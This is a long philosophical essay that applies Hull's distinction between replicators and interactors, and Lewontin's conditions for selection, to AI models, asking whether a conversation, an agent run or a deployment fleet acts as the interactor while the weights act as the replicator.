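# Whether the interactor in AI evolution is a conversation, an agent run or a whole deployment fleet

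## Replicators, interactors and the parts of a deployed AI model

Natural selection makes some kinds of thing more common than others because they survive and reproduce better and their offspring resemble them. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it can also apply to things that aren't alive. AI models have several of the features it needs. They differ from one another, people copy the ones they find useful, and developers often build new models from old ones. To describe this as evolution, we have to say what corresponds to the gene and what corresponds to the animal. The usual candidate for the gene is the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The counterpart of the animal is much less obvious. It could be a single conversation with a user, a long task the model works through on its own, or the whole fleet of copies a company runs at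 one time.

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) divided Darwin's argument into three conditions. The individuals in a population must vary in form, physiology or behaviour. The variants must differ in fitness, which here means the expected number of copies an entity leaves, or brings about, in the next period. Fitness must be heritable, so that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also do so. While all three conditions hold, the population will change.

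These conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and they do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The conditions do not require organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA, and mutants that replicated faster took over the mixture. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The RNA did not copy itself but relied on the enzyme that the experimenters supplied, much as a file on a company's servers relies on other software and hardware to copy it.

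### Two jobs under one name

Because Lewontin's conditions can hold for genes, organisms or groups, biologists spent years arguing over which was the "unit of selection", a debate recounted in *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith 2000). Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that it was the gene, because in a sexual species each organism's combination of genes breaks up at reproduction, while genes persist as copies over many generations. Critics such as Stephen Jay Gould replied that it was the organism, because selection acts on whole bodies, and a body cannot be divided into separate contributions from each gene.

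The philosopher David Hull argued in 1980 that the two sides were describing different roles. In his terms, there has to be a replicator, which passes its structure on, and an interactor, which interacts with the environment in a way that makes some structures spread more than others. According to the philosopher Lloyd's *Groups on Groups* (2000), both camps took up his paper, and this immediately resolved one apparent disagreement, because the gene's defenders had named the replicator and the organism's defenders had named the interactor.

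Hull changed his definitions of replicator and interactor between 1980 and 1988, and the changes matter for AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), Hull defined a replicator in 1980 as "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication", and an interactor as something that interacts directly with its environment, as a cohesive whole, so that replication is differential (some replicators leave more copies than others). In *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (1988), Hull defines a replicator as "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications", and an interactor as an entity that "interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment" such that "this interaction causes replication to be differential". The 1988 version drops "directly" from both definitions and adds "causes" to the definition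 of an interactor.

Godfrey-Smith illustrates the effect of dropping "directly" with an imagined organism whose DNA makes proteins and then breaks down. At the end of the organism's life, the proteins serve as the pattern for new DNA. The new DNA is a copy of the old by the 1988 definition but not by the 1980 one. Model weights can also be copied indirectly. An engineer may compress the file, split it into pieces, send them across a network and reassemble them at the other end. Under the 1988 definition, none of these steps stops the result from counting as a copy.

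Hull uses the word "causes" to rule out drift, which is change by chance rather than through interaction. If one of two equally good models ends up on more machines through an accident of scheduling, its weights have multiplied without selection. Philosophers also disagree about how strictly to interpret the word "cohesive."

The peppered moth is a simple example of replicators and interactors. In industrial England, soot darkened the trees, birds caught the pale moths that stood out against the bark, and the dark form became more common. The moths' cells copy the genes for wing colour, and the birds eat whole moths, so the genes are the replicators and the moths are the interactors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original population already included dark moths, and only their share rose. A thing can therefore be an interactor without being well designed or having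 acquired a new ability.

Dawkins called the moth's role a vehicle, which he defined as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride inside it". Hull's interactor, by contrast, does not have to contain the replicators. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains, Hull wanted a term that did not assume that replicators and interactors are linked only by the growth of an embryo into an adult. Hull also thought selection requires interactors as much as replicators, whereas Dawkins came to think that a good account of selection could leave vehicles out, and wrote that he had coined the word "not to praise it but to bury it".

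### What a deployed model consists of

A chatbot runs on a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time, periodically saving a copy of them called a checkpoint. A developer may keep many checkpoints from one round of training and offer only one to the public.

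To run a model, an operator (the developer or another company) loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips. A served copy is one set of the weights, loaded and answering requests. It may be spread over several chips and usually serves many users at once. The fleet is all the copies of one model that one operator serves at a given time, and the operator can enlarge or shrink it from hour to hour. If the developer has made the weights public, several operators may run fleets of the same model.

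A conversation is one chat session, from its first message to its last. The model's weights don't change during the session, and it works out each reply from those weights and the text so far. That text holds the conversation together, so different served copies can produce successive replies without the user noticing. An agent run is one extended task in which a model acts through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps and with its own memory and files. It can last for hours or longer and leave behind edited documents, sent messages or working software.

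The choice between Dawkins's term "vehicle" and Hull's "interactor" makes a practical difference here. A conversation contains text, and an agent run contains text and files, but neither contains weights. If the counterpart of the moth had to be a vehicle, the served copy would be the answer, perhaps with the fleet as a larger container, before anyone had examined what conversations and agent runs do. Hull defines an interactor by its effect on copying, wherever the weights are, so all the candidates remain possible.

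### Why the weights can be the replicator

Godfrey-Smith defines one thing as a replicate of another if the two are similar in the relevant respects and the earlier thing helped to produce the later one in a way that accounts for the similarity. This definition covers genes but not thumbs. A photocopied page meets it, although the machine does all the copying. A copied file of model weights also meets it, because the new file's numbers come from the old file.

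Some biologists and philosophers dislike the word "replicator" because it suggests a thing that copies itself. Lewontin objected that genes don't copy themselves, since a complex machinery of proteins makes new genes using the old ones as models. The same objection applies to weights, which need storage systems, networks and people who want another copy. It is a reason to doubt that replicators control the copying process, but it doesn't show that weights fail to replicate, unless genes fail to as well.

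Dawkins listed longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity as the marks of a good replicator, and model weights do well on each. A weights file can last as long as someone maintains it, copying it takes much less compute than training, and the copies are normally exact. Copying therefore supplies almost none of the variation that Lewontin's first condition requires. That variation has to come from training, which produces many different checkpoints and models.

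It also makes sense to treat the whole weights file as one replicator. Dawkins argued that sex shuffles genes and so limits how long a stretch of DNA can last as a unit, while asexual organisms pass on their whole genome together, so it counts as a single replicator. Developers normally copy a model's weights together too. They do sometimes average the weights of two related models, which is a kind of shuffling, and the case for treating the file as one unit would weaken if that became the usual way of making new models.

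### Four things that "copying the weights" can mean

People use words like "spreading" and "surviving" for at least four different things that can happen to a model, and something that causes one of them may have no effect on the others.

*Loading* puts the weights onto more servers. It enlarges a fleet, it happens quickly, and the operator can reverse it just as quickly.

*Downloading* gives a copy to someone outside the developer's control, which usually requires the developer to have published the weights. That person can run, alter or share the copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

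*Succession* is the use of the weights as the starting point of a new model. Training software copies the file and then adjusts the numbers. After light further training, the result keeps most of the old structure, so "largely intact" is a fair description. After much more training, it may not be, and neither Hull nor Godfrey-Smith draws a sharp line between the two cases. Lewontin's conditions require only a correlation between parent and offspring, so a line of successors could evolve by natural selection even if no set of numbers stayed largely intact over many generations. A developer can also train a fresh network on an older model's answers. The new network may come to behave like the old one, but its numbers do not derive from the old file, so the weights have not replicated.

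*Preservation* means keeping the file in storage, which is persistence rather than copying. Hull makes the same distinction with the solar system, which has lasted and changed for a very long time but forms no lineage because nothing was replicated. A company that backs up an old model does create a second file, but keeping both files from one year to the next adds no further copies. Preservation still matters because nobody can load, download or train from a file that no longer exists.

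The four do not always occur together. A company can withdraw a model from service, so that it is no longer loaded, but keep the file and train a successor from it. People can keep downloading a model with published weights after its developer stops serving it. In Hull's terms, each case needs its own account of what interacted with what, because whatever causes a model to be loaded does not necessarily cause a successor to be trained from it.

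### Copies that have no descendants

Dawkins also distinguished germ-line replicators, which are potential ancestors of an indefinitely long line of copies, from dead-end replicators, which are not. This distinction applies to served copies in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* gives the example of a chicken, where the DNA in its egg is germ-line and the DNA in its wing is dead-end. The wing's cells copy their DNA many times as the wing grows, but that line of copies stops when the bird dies.

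In a simple serving arrangement, the operator loads each served copy of the weights from a master file in storage. When demand falls, the software clears the served copy from the chips' memory without it ever having been copied. Every copy in a fleet of thousands may come directly from the master file. Hull says that a gene that only served as a template, and whose copies never produced copies in turn, would not be a replicator. Weights would fail this test if they were only ever loaded from a master file. They pass because other copies do have descendants, since people who download a file pass it on and developers train successors from successors.

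A served copy holds every number in the master file it was filled from, so it could start a new line, but it has no regular route to doing so. The philosopher Robert Brandon, quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), held that the potential is what counts, so that a gene in a sperm cell that never fertilises an egg is still germ-line. But a sperm cell does have a regular route to becoming an ancestor. A served copy without one is closer to the cell in the wing, which also holds a full genome. A served copy does become a parent if the software fills each new machine from a neighbouring one, or if a thief copies the weights off a running server.

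Served copies may still undergo selection even though they are dead ends. Hull counts the immune system's response to infection as a selection process, although it happens within one body. Immune cells mutate, the ones that bind the invader multiply, and the results are lost when the animal dies. The rise and fall in the number of served copies could be selection of this short-lived kind. The parallel is loose, since immune cells descend from one another and vary as they go, while the served copies in one fleet all carry the same weights. Lewontin's first condition, variation, therefore fails inside a fleet, so any selection on which models get loaded has to be between different models that compete for machines or customers.

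Dawkins also separated active replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied, from passive ones, such as DNA that a cell never transcribes. A checkpoint that nobody ever runs is passive because its numbers can't affect what happens to it. The weights become active when someone runs them, which in a deployed model happens mostly in served copies. So the copies that act are often not the ones that leave descendants. Similarly, the DNA in a hen's wing leaves no descendants, but the wing may help her escape a fox and pass on the DNA in her eggs. Served copies of an AI model affect the stored file's future through people, who decide whether to load the file again, download it, train from it or delete it.

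## What it takes to interact as a cohesive whole

A moth is clearly a cohesive whole, because its parts grow from one cell, stay together, and die together when a bird catches it. A chat session is harder to judge. Its text links each reply to the earlier ones, but it has no body, different machines may produce successive replies, and the user may leave and return a month later. Hull's phrase "as a cohesive whole" leaves open how cohesive an interactor has to be. Philosophers' interpretations range from requiring a sharply bounded individual to requiring no cohesion at all, so the answer for AI depends partly on which interpretation we accept.

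### Bounded individuals

Hull set a strict standard for individuals. In 1978 he described them as "spatiotemporally localized cohesive and continuous entities", and in 1980 he added that they have "reasonably sharp beginnings and endings in time". He thought genes, organisms and species had to be individuals of this kind to play their roles in evolution. In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, a manuscript submitted to *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in December 2025, the philosopher Guido Prieto collects these passages to dispute the idea behind them.

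Hull counted species as individuals, and he considered a species "localized" because it begins at a particular place and time and descent connects its members. Those members may still live on several continents. An animal on another planet that happened to look exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger, whereas an atom with the right number of protons is gold wherever it comes from.

Among the parts of a deployed model, a served copy fits Hull's description best, since it has a definite location, beginning and end. A conversation has a clear beginning, but its end is vague and its location changes whenever another machine takes over. If Hull's descriptions of 1978 and 1980 were the whole test, a conversation would be a doubtful interactor even before we considered its effect on the copying of the weights.

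### Parts that share a fate

According to Prieto, Hull wanted interactors to be cohesive because their parts have to respond to the environment as a unit for selection to act on them together. This condition is called common fate, meaning that the parts survive, spread or perish together. It does not require an interactor to have sharp edges or a fixed location.

Lewontin's 1970 paper on the units of selection uses the example of the myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years milder strains had become common. Inside a single rabbit, a strain that multiplies faster should crowd out a slower one. But mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits, and they bite live ones. When a fast strain kills its rabbit quickly, all the virus in that rabbit can no longer spread, including any slower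 strain. The virus particles in one rabbit therefore share a fate, even though they are separate and compete for the same cells.

Parts can also share a common fate without affecting one another. If a bird eats a bee, all the pollen on the bee's legs is lost, although no grain affected any other. Similarly, an operator who withdraws a model removes all its served copies, whether or not they ever exchanged information.

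People sometimes impose a shared fate or a shared inheritance on a group from outside, and biologists disagree about how much such cases prove. Lean, Doolittle and Bielawski conclude in *Community-level evolutionary processes* (2022) that experiments on selection among whole ecological communities give only weak support for community selection in nature, because the experiments build community-level inheritance into their design. This objection has less force for AI models, because the operators who load and withdraw them are a permanent part of their environment, so what operators impose is what actually happens to the models.

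### Parts that affect one another's fitness

A weaker reading requires only that the parts affect one another's success, not that they share a common fate. Suárez and Lloyd (2023), whom Prieto quotes on this point, write in *Units of Selection* that scholars usually reduce the cohesion of an interactor to the existence of some indirect genetic effects among its components. An indirect genetic effect is an effect of one individual's genes on another individual's traits or success. For example, a hen with genes for aggression may lower the number of eggs her cage-mates lay. Within a single body, the counterpart is epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on which other genes are present.

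Suárez and Lloyd expect such effects to align the components' fitnesses, so that what is good for one tends to be good for the others. They also expect the whole to acquire an emergent fitness, which is not just the sum of its parts' separate contributions.

Alignment is a stronger condition than influence. Two seedlings competing for the same patch of light strongly affect each other's fitness, but one gains what the other loses. Cohesion doesn't require cooperation, though. *Community-level cohesion without cooperation* describes a mathematical model in which microbial species compete for resources and two established communities then mix. Whether a species survives the mixing depends more on the "fitness" of its original community than on its own performance. The species in each community have divided up the available resources, which is enough to tie their prospects together without any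 of them helping another.

Prieto concludes from this literature that an interactor needs very little individuality, which he breaks into three properties. A thing has *unity* if something holds its parts together and a boundary separates what belongs to it from what does not. It has *identity* if it is distinct from other things and remains the same thing over time. It has *autonomy* if it exists in its own right and not merely as a part or aspect of something else.

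He then asks which of these an interactor must have. He argues that autonomy is unnecessary because a collective can affect the copying of replicators while depending almost entirely on its members for its existence. Identity is also unnecessary, since an interactor can be short-lived or change its membership. An interactor needs only minimal unity: its parts must influence one another's fitness, but it doesn't need a clear boundary.

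If Prieto is right, a conversation or agent run could be an interactor even if it lasts only ten minutes, depends entirely on the weights and the chips, or is produced by several served copies taking turns. Its parts would still have to affect one another's success, and it would still have to affect copying.

### Interactors without cohesion

Some philosophers and biologists would remove even this minimum. Papale and Doolittle's *Towards a More General Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection* (2024) uses Hull's framework to extend Darwinian explanation to more kinds of things, and Prieto cites it as a general account of interactors without cohesion. Doolittle's *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025) applies Hull's scheme to everything alive. Gaia is James Lovelock's name for the Earth's living things and their surroundings, seen as one self-regulating system. Critics had objected that Gaia cannot evolve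 by natural selection because it has no offspring. Doolittle replies that an interactor does not need offspring and only has to persist or fail to persist, so that some replicators last and others do not.

His example is a chemostat, a vessel in which biologists keep a population of growing cells at a constant density. Suppose the cells of one clone (one cell and all its descendants) vary in the temperature at which they grow best, while the cells of another clone all grow best at the same temperature. If the vessel stays at that temperature, variability is a handicap, because many of the variable clone's cells grow badly or not at all. If the temperature fluctuates, the variable clone is more likely to outlast the other, since some of its cells will suit each new temperature. Only the clone can have this variability, because a single cell has just one preferred temperature.

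This clone fails the test of common fate because it persists only if some of its cells live while others die. Anyone who finds the example convincing has to give up common fate as a requirement, at least for clones.

Doolittle goes further and counts patterns and processes as interactors. In the nitrogen cycle, different microbes carry out different chemical steps, and the cycle continues even as the species performing each step change. Doolittle thinks such a pattern recruits organisms able to perform its steps, making their genes more common than they would otherwise be. Similar reasoning applies to holobionts, which are animals or plants together with the microbes in and on them. The host often acquires its microbes anew each generation, so the combination has no single line of descent. Hazelwood's *Beanbag Holobionts* (2025) traces the dispute over whether holobionts are evolutionary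 individuals to two accounts of natural selection, one that prioritizes stable lineages and one that prioritizes stable traits.

In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), who defend the Gaia hypothesis themselves, object to Doolittle's Darwinian defence of it. They agree that persistence is an important mechanism but don't think it matters whether it counts as Darwinian. They also repeat other critics' complaint that Doolittle has to stretch Darwin until he is "unrecognisable".

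A milder version of this complaint applies to deployed models. Suppose a company needs a newsletter every Monday and gives the job to whichever model is cheapest. The job persists while the models change, and it causes some weights to be loaded more than others. By Doolittle's standard, the Monday newsletter plausibly counts as an interactor. Treating it as one might be useful for studying demand for AI, but the standard makes "cohesive whole" useless for choosing between a conversation, an agent run and a fleet, because almost anything that recurs and affects copying will qualify.

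### Whether loose collectives are cohesive enough

Other philosophers think the mainstream view is already too permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Austin Booth, Pierrick Bourrat and Samir Okasha among those who have objected that the concept of an interactor is too vague, or that the collectives proposed as interactors aren't cohesive enough to qualify. A flock of birds, for example, has no skin, no shared digestion and no fixed membership, so it can seem odd to give it the same role in evolution as a single bird.

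Lloyd, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, replies that most of these critics have confused interactors with bearers of adaptations. An adaptation in the demanding sense is a feature, such as the beaks of Darwin's finches, that selection has built up over many generations and that looks engineered for its purpose. An interactor needs no such feature, as the peppered moth showed. Suppose birds in large flocks keep warmer on winter nights, so more of them survive. Flock size then affects the birds' fitness, even if no bird has a special role and nothing about the flock looks designed. Okasha notes that selection among groups does not usually give groups the "internal harmony" of a typical organism. Lloyd can accept this, because in her view harmony is evidence about adaptation but not much evidence about interaction.

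Lloyd also rejects the charge of vagueness. Biologists who study selection in groups represent cohesion as emergent fitness and estimate it statistically, chiefly with contextual analysis, which regresses fitness on both an individual's own trait and its group's trait.

Lloyd's reply is effective against critics who want flocks to be organised like bodies, but less so against someone who thinks cohesion is a separate requirement from having an effect on copying. If a collective is cohesive whenever it has emergent fitness, then Hull's phrase "as a cohesive whole" adds little to the rest of his definition, and whether something is an interactor depends almost entirely on its effect on copying. Lloyd may accept that, but Hull probably would not have, because he thought individuality was inherent in selection.

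The distinction between interaction and adaptation is especially useful for AI because people design the products in which models run. A chat session may look well organised because engineers built the interface that way, and an agent may keep tidy notes because its developer wrote software to do that. Intricate organisation in an animal is a clue to past selection, but in a deployed model it could come from selection, design or both. We therefore can't infer the level of selection from how organised a conversation, agent run or fleet looks.

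### Adding up the parts

Around 1980 the philosopher William Wimsatt proposed a way to decide which level matters in a particular case, based on whether fitness is additive, meaning that each part contributes a fixed amount whatever the other parts are. In Wimsatt's account, a kind of entity is a unit of selection if its members have heritable differences in fitness that do not depend on context, and if those differences do not already appear as context-independent differences among the members' parts. Lloyd developed the idea into a test for interactors.

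Sickle-cell disease shows how the test works. Each person inherits two copies of a certain gene, each either the common version or the sickle version. People with one sickle copy have some protection against malaria, while people with two have a serious blood disease. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a malarial region 90% of people with two common copies survive to adulthood, as do 100% of those with one of each and 20% of those with two sickle copies.

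In these figures, replacing a common copy with a sickle copy raises survival by 10 percentage points if the person's other copy is common, and lowers it by 80 points if the other copy is sickle. The pair has a fixed effect on survival but the sickle copy alone does not, so by Wimsatt's test, selection acts on the pair, or on the person who carries it, and not on the single gene.

Suppose instead that survival is 80% with no copies of a helpful version of a gene, 90% with one copy and 100% with two. Each copy adds exactly 10 points whether or not the other is present, so the differences in survival between people are just the sum of the differences between their genes. By the test, the gene becomes the unit of selection. But malaria still kills whole people in the same way as before, and it is hard to see why simpler arithmetic should change the thing that meets the environment from a person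 to a gene.

The average difference in survival between the two versions of the gene also depends on how common each version is. In the original example, when sickle copies are very rare, nearly all of them are paired with a common copy, so their carriers' survival averages close to 100%, against about 90% for the common version. When one copy in nine is a sickle copy, both averages are about 91%, even though malaria and the blood disease work the same way in both populations.

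Godfrey-Smith argued in 1992 that Wimsatt's and Lloyd's proposals were ambiguous, and that no interpretation of them gave an acceptable test of the level of selection. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson also rejected the additivity test in their 1994 review of the philosophical work on the subject. The test fails for groups in the standard model of altruism, where each altruist gives up some of its own offspring and adds a fixed amount to its group's output. The groups' outputs are then sums, yet groups with more altruists still outgrow the others, which is the only reason altruism can spread.

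Non-additive effects are still worth looking for, because they give us a reason to treat the parts as a whole. If one bad step in a long coding task can ruin the value of ninety-nine good ones, the steps do not succeed or fail separately. Additive effects, however, do not show that each part is a separate interactor. If every satisfactory conversation added the same small amount to an operator's willingness to keep serving a model, the effects would add up perfectly, but we could not tell from this alone whether the interactor was the conversation or the fleet.

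### Screening off

Robert Brandon suggested a different test in 1982, using an idea from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. One factor *screens off* another if, once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, A screens off B from the outcome E when

P(E | A and B) = P(E | A), while P(E | A) ≠ P(E | B).

The vertical bar means "given". The first equation means that adding B to A does not change the probability of E, and the rest of the condition means that B alone is not as good a guide to E as A.

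The peppered moth is an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose that in a sooty wood 60% of dark moths survive the season and 30% of pale ones. A researcher dusts half of the genetically pale moths with soot. If birds respond only to colour, 60% of the dusted moths survive, like the naturally dark ones. If we know only that a moth has genes for pale wings, our best estimate of its chance of survival is 45%, the average of the two halves. Once we know that it looks dark, the estimate is 60% whatever its genes, so its appearance screens off its genes from its survival.

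Brandon used screening off to explain why selection acts directly on the moth and only indirectly on its genes. He extended the idea to groups by proposing that selection occurs at a given level when the entities there differ in reproduction and their fitness screens off fitness at every other level. In the myxoma case, we would ask whether the fitness of the whole infection in a rabbit predicts how many new rabbits it will reach, and whether facts about individual virus particles would improve the prediction.

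Sober's main objection is that when causes form a chain, later ones tend to screen off earlier ones. A moth's colour screens off its genes because colour comes between the genes and the bird. But being noticed by a bird comes later still, and it screens off colour. It would be silly to conclude that colour played no part in selection, or that selection acts on being noticed and not on moths. The test tends to favour the most immediate cause, which isn't always the one we want.

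Applying the screening-off test to the whole causal chain would give an absurd result for a deployed model. The weights affect the reply, the reply affects the customer's opinion, and the opinion affects whether the customer renews a subscription. Renewals affect how many servers the operator orders, and the order determines how many copies the software loads. The server order would therefore screen off everything else and become the interactor.

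If we know everything about the members of a group, including which of them are together and how they affect one another, the group's overall fitness cannot add any information. Whether the members screen off the group therefore depends on how much of their situation we include in their description, and people arguing about levels of selection disagree about how much to include.

The test works better when it compares two candidates in the same position in the chain. Suppose several served copies produce successive replies in one conversation. If the user's reaction depends on the text and would have been the same whichever machines had produced it, the conversation screens off the served copies. This is a good reason not to treat the served copy as the interactor, though it doesn't prove that the conversation is.

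Brandon's argument also holds when restated as an experiment. The researcher with the soot changed the moth's appearance but not its genes, and its survival changed. If she had changed its genes without changing its wing colour, the birds would have treated it the same. Asking what would happen if we changed one thing and kept others fixed is more informative than looking for correlations. It also avoids the absurd result about server orders, because changing a conversation can have an effect through an order or without one.

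### The aphid clone

An aphid clone may be the closest biological parallel to a model that runs as many identical copies. In spring a female aphid hatches from an egg and gives birth to daughters without mating, and her daughters do the same. By late summer one egg may have produced thousands of insects on many different plants, all with the same genes apart from rare mutations. In autumn the clone produces males and females that mate, and the females lay the eggs that survive the winter.

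The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that all the aphids produced between one sexual generation and the next make up a single *evolutionary individual* in separate pieces. On this view, a ladybird that eats one aphid removes part of an individual, as a caterpillar does when it eats one leaf. Janzen took the same view of dandelions, many of which set seed without fertilisation, and compared a dandelion clone to a very large tree with no trunk or main branches. Prieto traces the idea to Thomas Huxley, who proposed in 1852 that an individual is everything that develops from one fertilised egg.

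The botanist John Harper and Dawkins objected that the important event is a *bottleneck*, not sex. A bottleneck is a stage at which the new organism consists of very little material, sometimes a single cell. A mutation in that cell will be present throughout the new body, so bodies that begin this way can differ from one another as wholes, and selection can act on those differences. An aphid born without a father begins as a single cell, so by this standard each aphid is a separate individual. A strawberry plant that spreads by runners has only grown, not reproduced, because each new plantlet starts from many cells of the old one.

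Harper and Dawkins count aphids separately because a new aphid can differ genetically from its mother. Served copies of one model do not normally differ at all, so Harper and Dawkins have less reason to object to Janzen's way of counting for a fleet. If one served copy handles a request that another would have handled, nothing changes for the weights, just as a clone gains nothing when one aphid takes a feeding place from its sister.

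But Janzen was counting individuals, and an evolutionary individual in his sense need not be an interactor. Aphids with identical genes can live in fields miles apart. A frost may kill those in one field and spare those in the other, and the survivors may never have affected the dead. Bodies with the same replicator do not necessarily meet the environment together, so we cannot tell whether a fleet is an interactor just from the fact that all its served copies have the same weights.

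### Two questions for each candidate

For the conversation, the agent run and the fleet, we can ask two questions.

A candidate may count as cohesive because it has clear limits in space and time, as Hull wanted, because its parts share a fate, or only because its parts affect one another's success. These properties don't always go together. A conversation's early messages affect its later ones whether or not it has a clear end, and served copies can share a fate without affecting one another. Doolittle's loosest standard helps little in choosing between candidates, since nearly all of them would meet it.

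*Would changing a candidate interactor's performance alone change how much the weights are copied?* "Alone" means that the weights and the performance of everything else at the same level stay the same. For a conversation, the test is whether anyone would load, download, preserve or build on the weights less if it went badly instead of well, perhaps because of a network fault or a poorly written instruction from the operator. The effect may be very small and still count. The death of one moth hardly changes the frequency of a gene, but natural selection consists of such deaths. For selection to follow, however, the differences in performance must also depend on which weights are running, as a moth's colour depends on its genes. Otherwise the result is drift.

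More than one candidate may qualify as an interactor. Virus particles compete inside a rabbit while whole infections compete to reach the next rabbit, and Hull's scheme allows selection to act at both levels at once.

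## The single conversation

When a user sends a chatbot a message, the software passes the whole conversation, ending with the new message, to a served copy of the model. Because the weights don't change during a session, this text is the copy's only record of what the user wrote earlier.

### How a served copy answers one message

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of billions of requests to Alibaba's AI models, describes two phases after that. In the prefill phase, the served copy processes all the input tokens and produces the first token of the reply. In the decoding phase, it generates the rest one token at a time, adding each new token to the text from which it calculates the next. It stops when it generates an end marker or reaches a length limit.

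The served copy stores some of its intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation for every new token. For each token it has processed, it keeps pairs of number lists, each made up of a *key* and a *value*. The key works like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. To calculate the next token, the network compares a query with all the stored keys and draws mostly on the values whose keys match it best.

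The cache links each new token to everything before it. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the calculation at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens. Some of these links carry plans as well as facts. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern representing "rabbit" was active before Claude had generated any of the new line, which did end in "rabbit".

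A served copy handles many conversations at once, processing them as a batch with a separate cache for each. No text passes between the conversations, but they share the chips' time. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests that a model-hosting company handled between April 2025 and April 2026. When a served copy was overloaded, the wait for the first token of a reply rose sharply, especially for long inputs. Conversations in a batch therefore compete for the chips' time, somewhat as seedlings compete for light.

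When the user writes again, a program called the load balancer chooses which served copy will answer. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, it first picks out the few least busy copies, then chooses the one among them that is likely to have most of the conversation in its cache. One heavy user's requests stayed mostly on one served copy at quiet times but spread over many at busy times.

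A served copy that receives a conversation it has not handled before usually rebuilds the cache by processing the whole text again. Moving the old cache is possible but slow. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens with the model MiniMax-M2.5, the cache takes up about 27 gigabytes, while the text would fit in a megabyte. Sending the cache over a fast network link takes 2.7 seconds.

Some operators split even a single reply between two copies of the weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek processes input on groups of four servers and generates output on groups of 18, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

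### What holds the conversation together

A conversation can continue from its saved text alone, because a served copy of the model can recalculate everything else, including the cache. A user who returns after a month can carry on where the conversation stopped.

In serving records, Nixon and colleagues found that most requests reused either nearly all of their input from the cache or almost none of it. They explain that a request either continues an earlier exchange and inherits its text, or starts a new one. Earlier research they cite found that one user's requests rarely reuse another user's cache. A served copy's work therefore divides fairly cleanly into conversations, even though it runs many of them at once.

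A large share of conversations consist of one question and one answer, so the whole unit is just the reply. In 12 hours of requests to DeepSeek's R1 model on Alibaba's platform, Xiang and colleagues could link only about a tenth of the requests to a conversation with more than one turn, and those conversations averaged 3.5 turns. Some of the other requests may have belonged to conversations that extended beyond the 12 hours, and many probably came from programs rather than people.

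### The thread as the thing people talk to

Philosophers have examined the same facts to work out what a person is talking to when they talk to a chatbot. David Chalmers considers four answers in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). The first is the model itself, but the weights are only numbers until some machine runs them. The second is a particular piece of hardware, but a conversation can move between machines, and each machine handles many conversations. The third is the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the work. Chalmers objects that a product can switch models partway through a conversation without the user feeling that they are talking to someone new.

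Chalmers settles on the *thread*, a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes his definition of succession: one instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversational history as its own context. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison of a thread to the shopping cart on a retail website. Machines around the world may store and display the cart, but it is still one cart that a customer can rely on.

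The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks too little connects the steps of a conversation for it to be a single individual. One step might run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, with only a transcript passing between them. He compares this to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time, and even very full notes would not mean that a patient had the same doctor at every appointment. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) disagree, arguing that the character a user talks to can be continuous even when several instances of a model produce it.

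Beckmann and Butlin also disagree with Birch, but they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. They point out that when a conversation moves to another running copy of the same model, the new copy repeats essentially the same calculations on the text and builds nearly the same cache. A different model cannot use the old cache and has to build its own. If the switch to a different model happened just after Claude had written "His hunger", the plan to end on "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might finish the line with "lifelong habit" instead. They conclude that a conversation that switches models in this way contains two successive minds.

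### Whether a thread meets Hull's requirement

Hull's definition of an interactor does not mention minds, so most of this dispute can stay open. In Birch's clinic, the patient has several doctors but one course of treatment. A wrong diagnosis at the first appointment can spoil the next four. By the end the patient has recovered or hasn't, and may change clinics as a result. The course of treatment can affect that choice whether or not we count the doctors as one person.

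A conversation of several turns is cohesive in the same way. The network calculates every token from all the earlier ones, and a wrong fourth reply can make the three good ones before it useless to the user. The parts therefore affect one another's success, which is all Prieto requires for an interactor to be unified.

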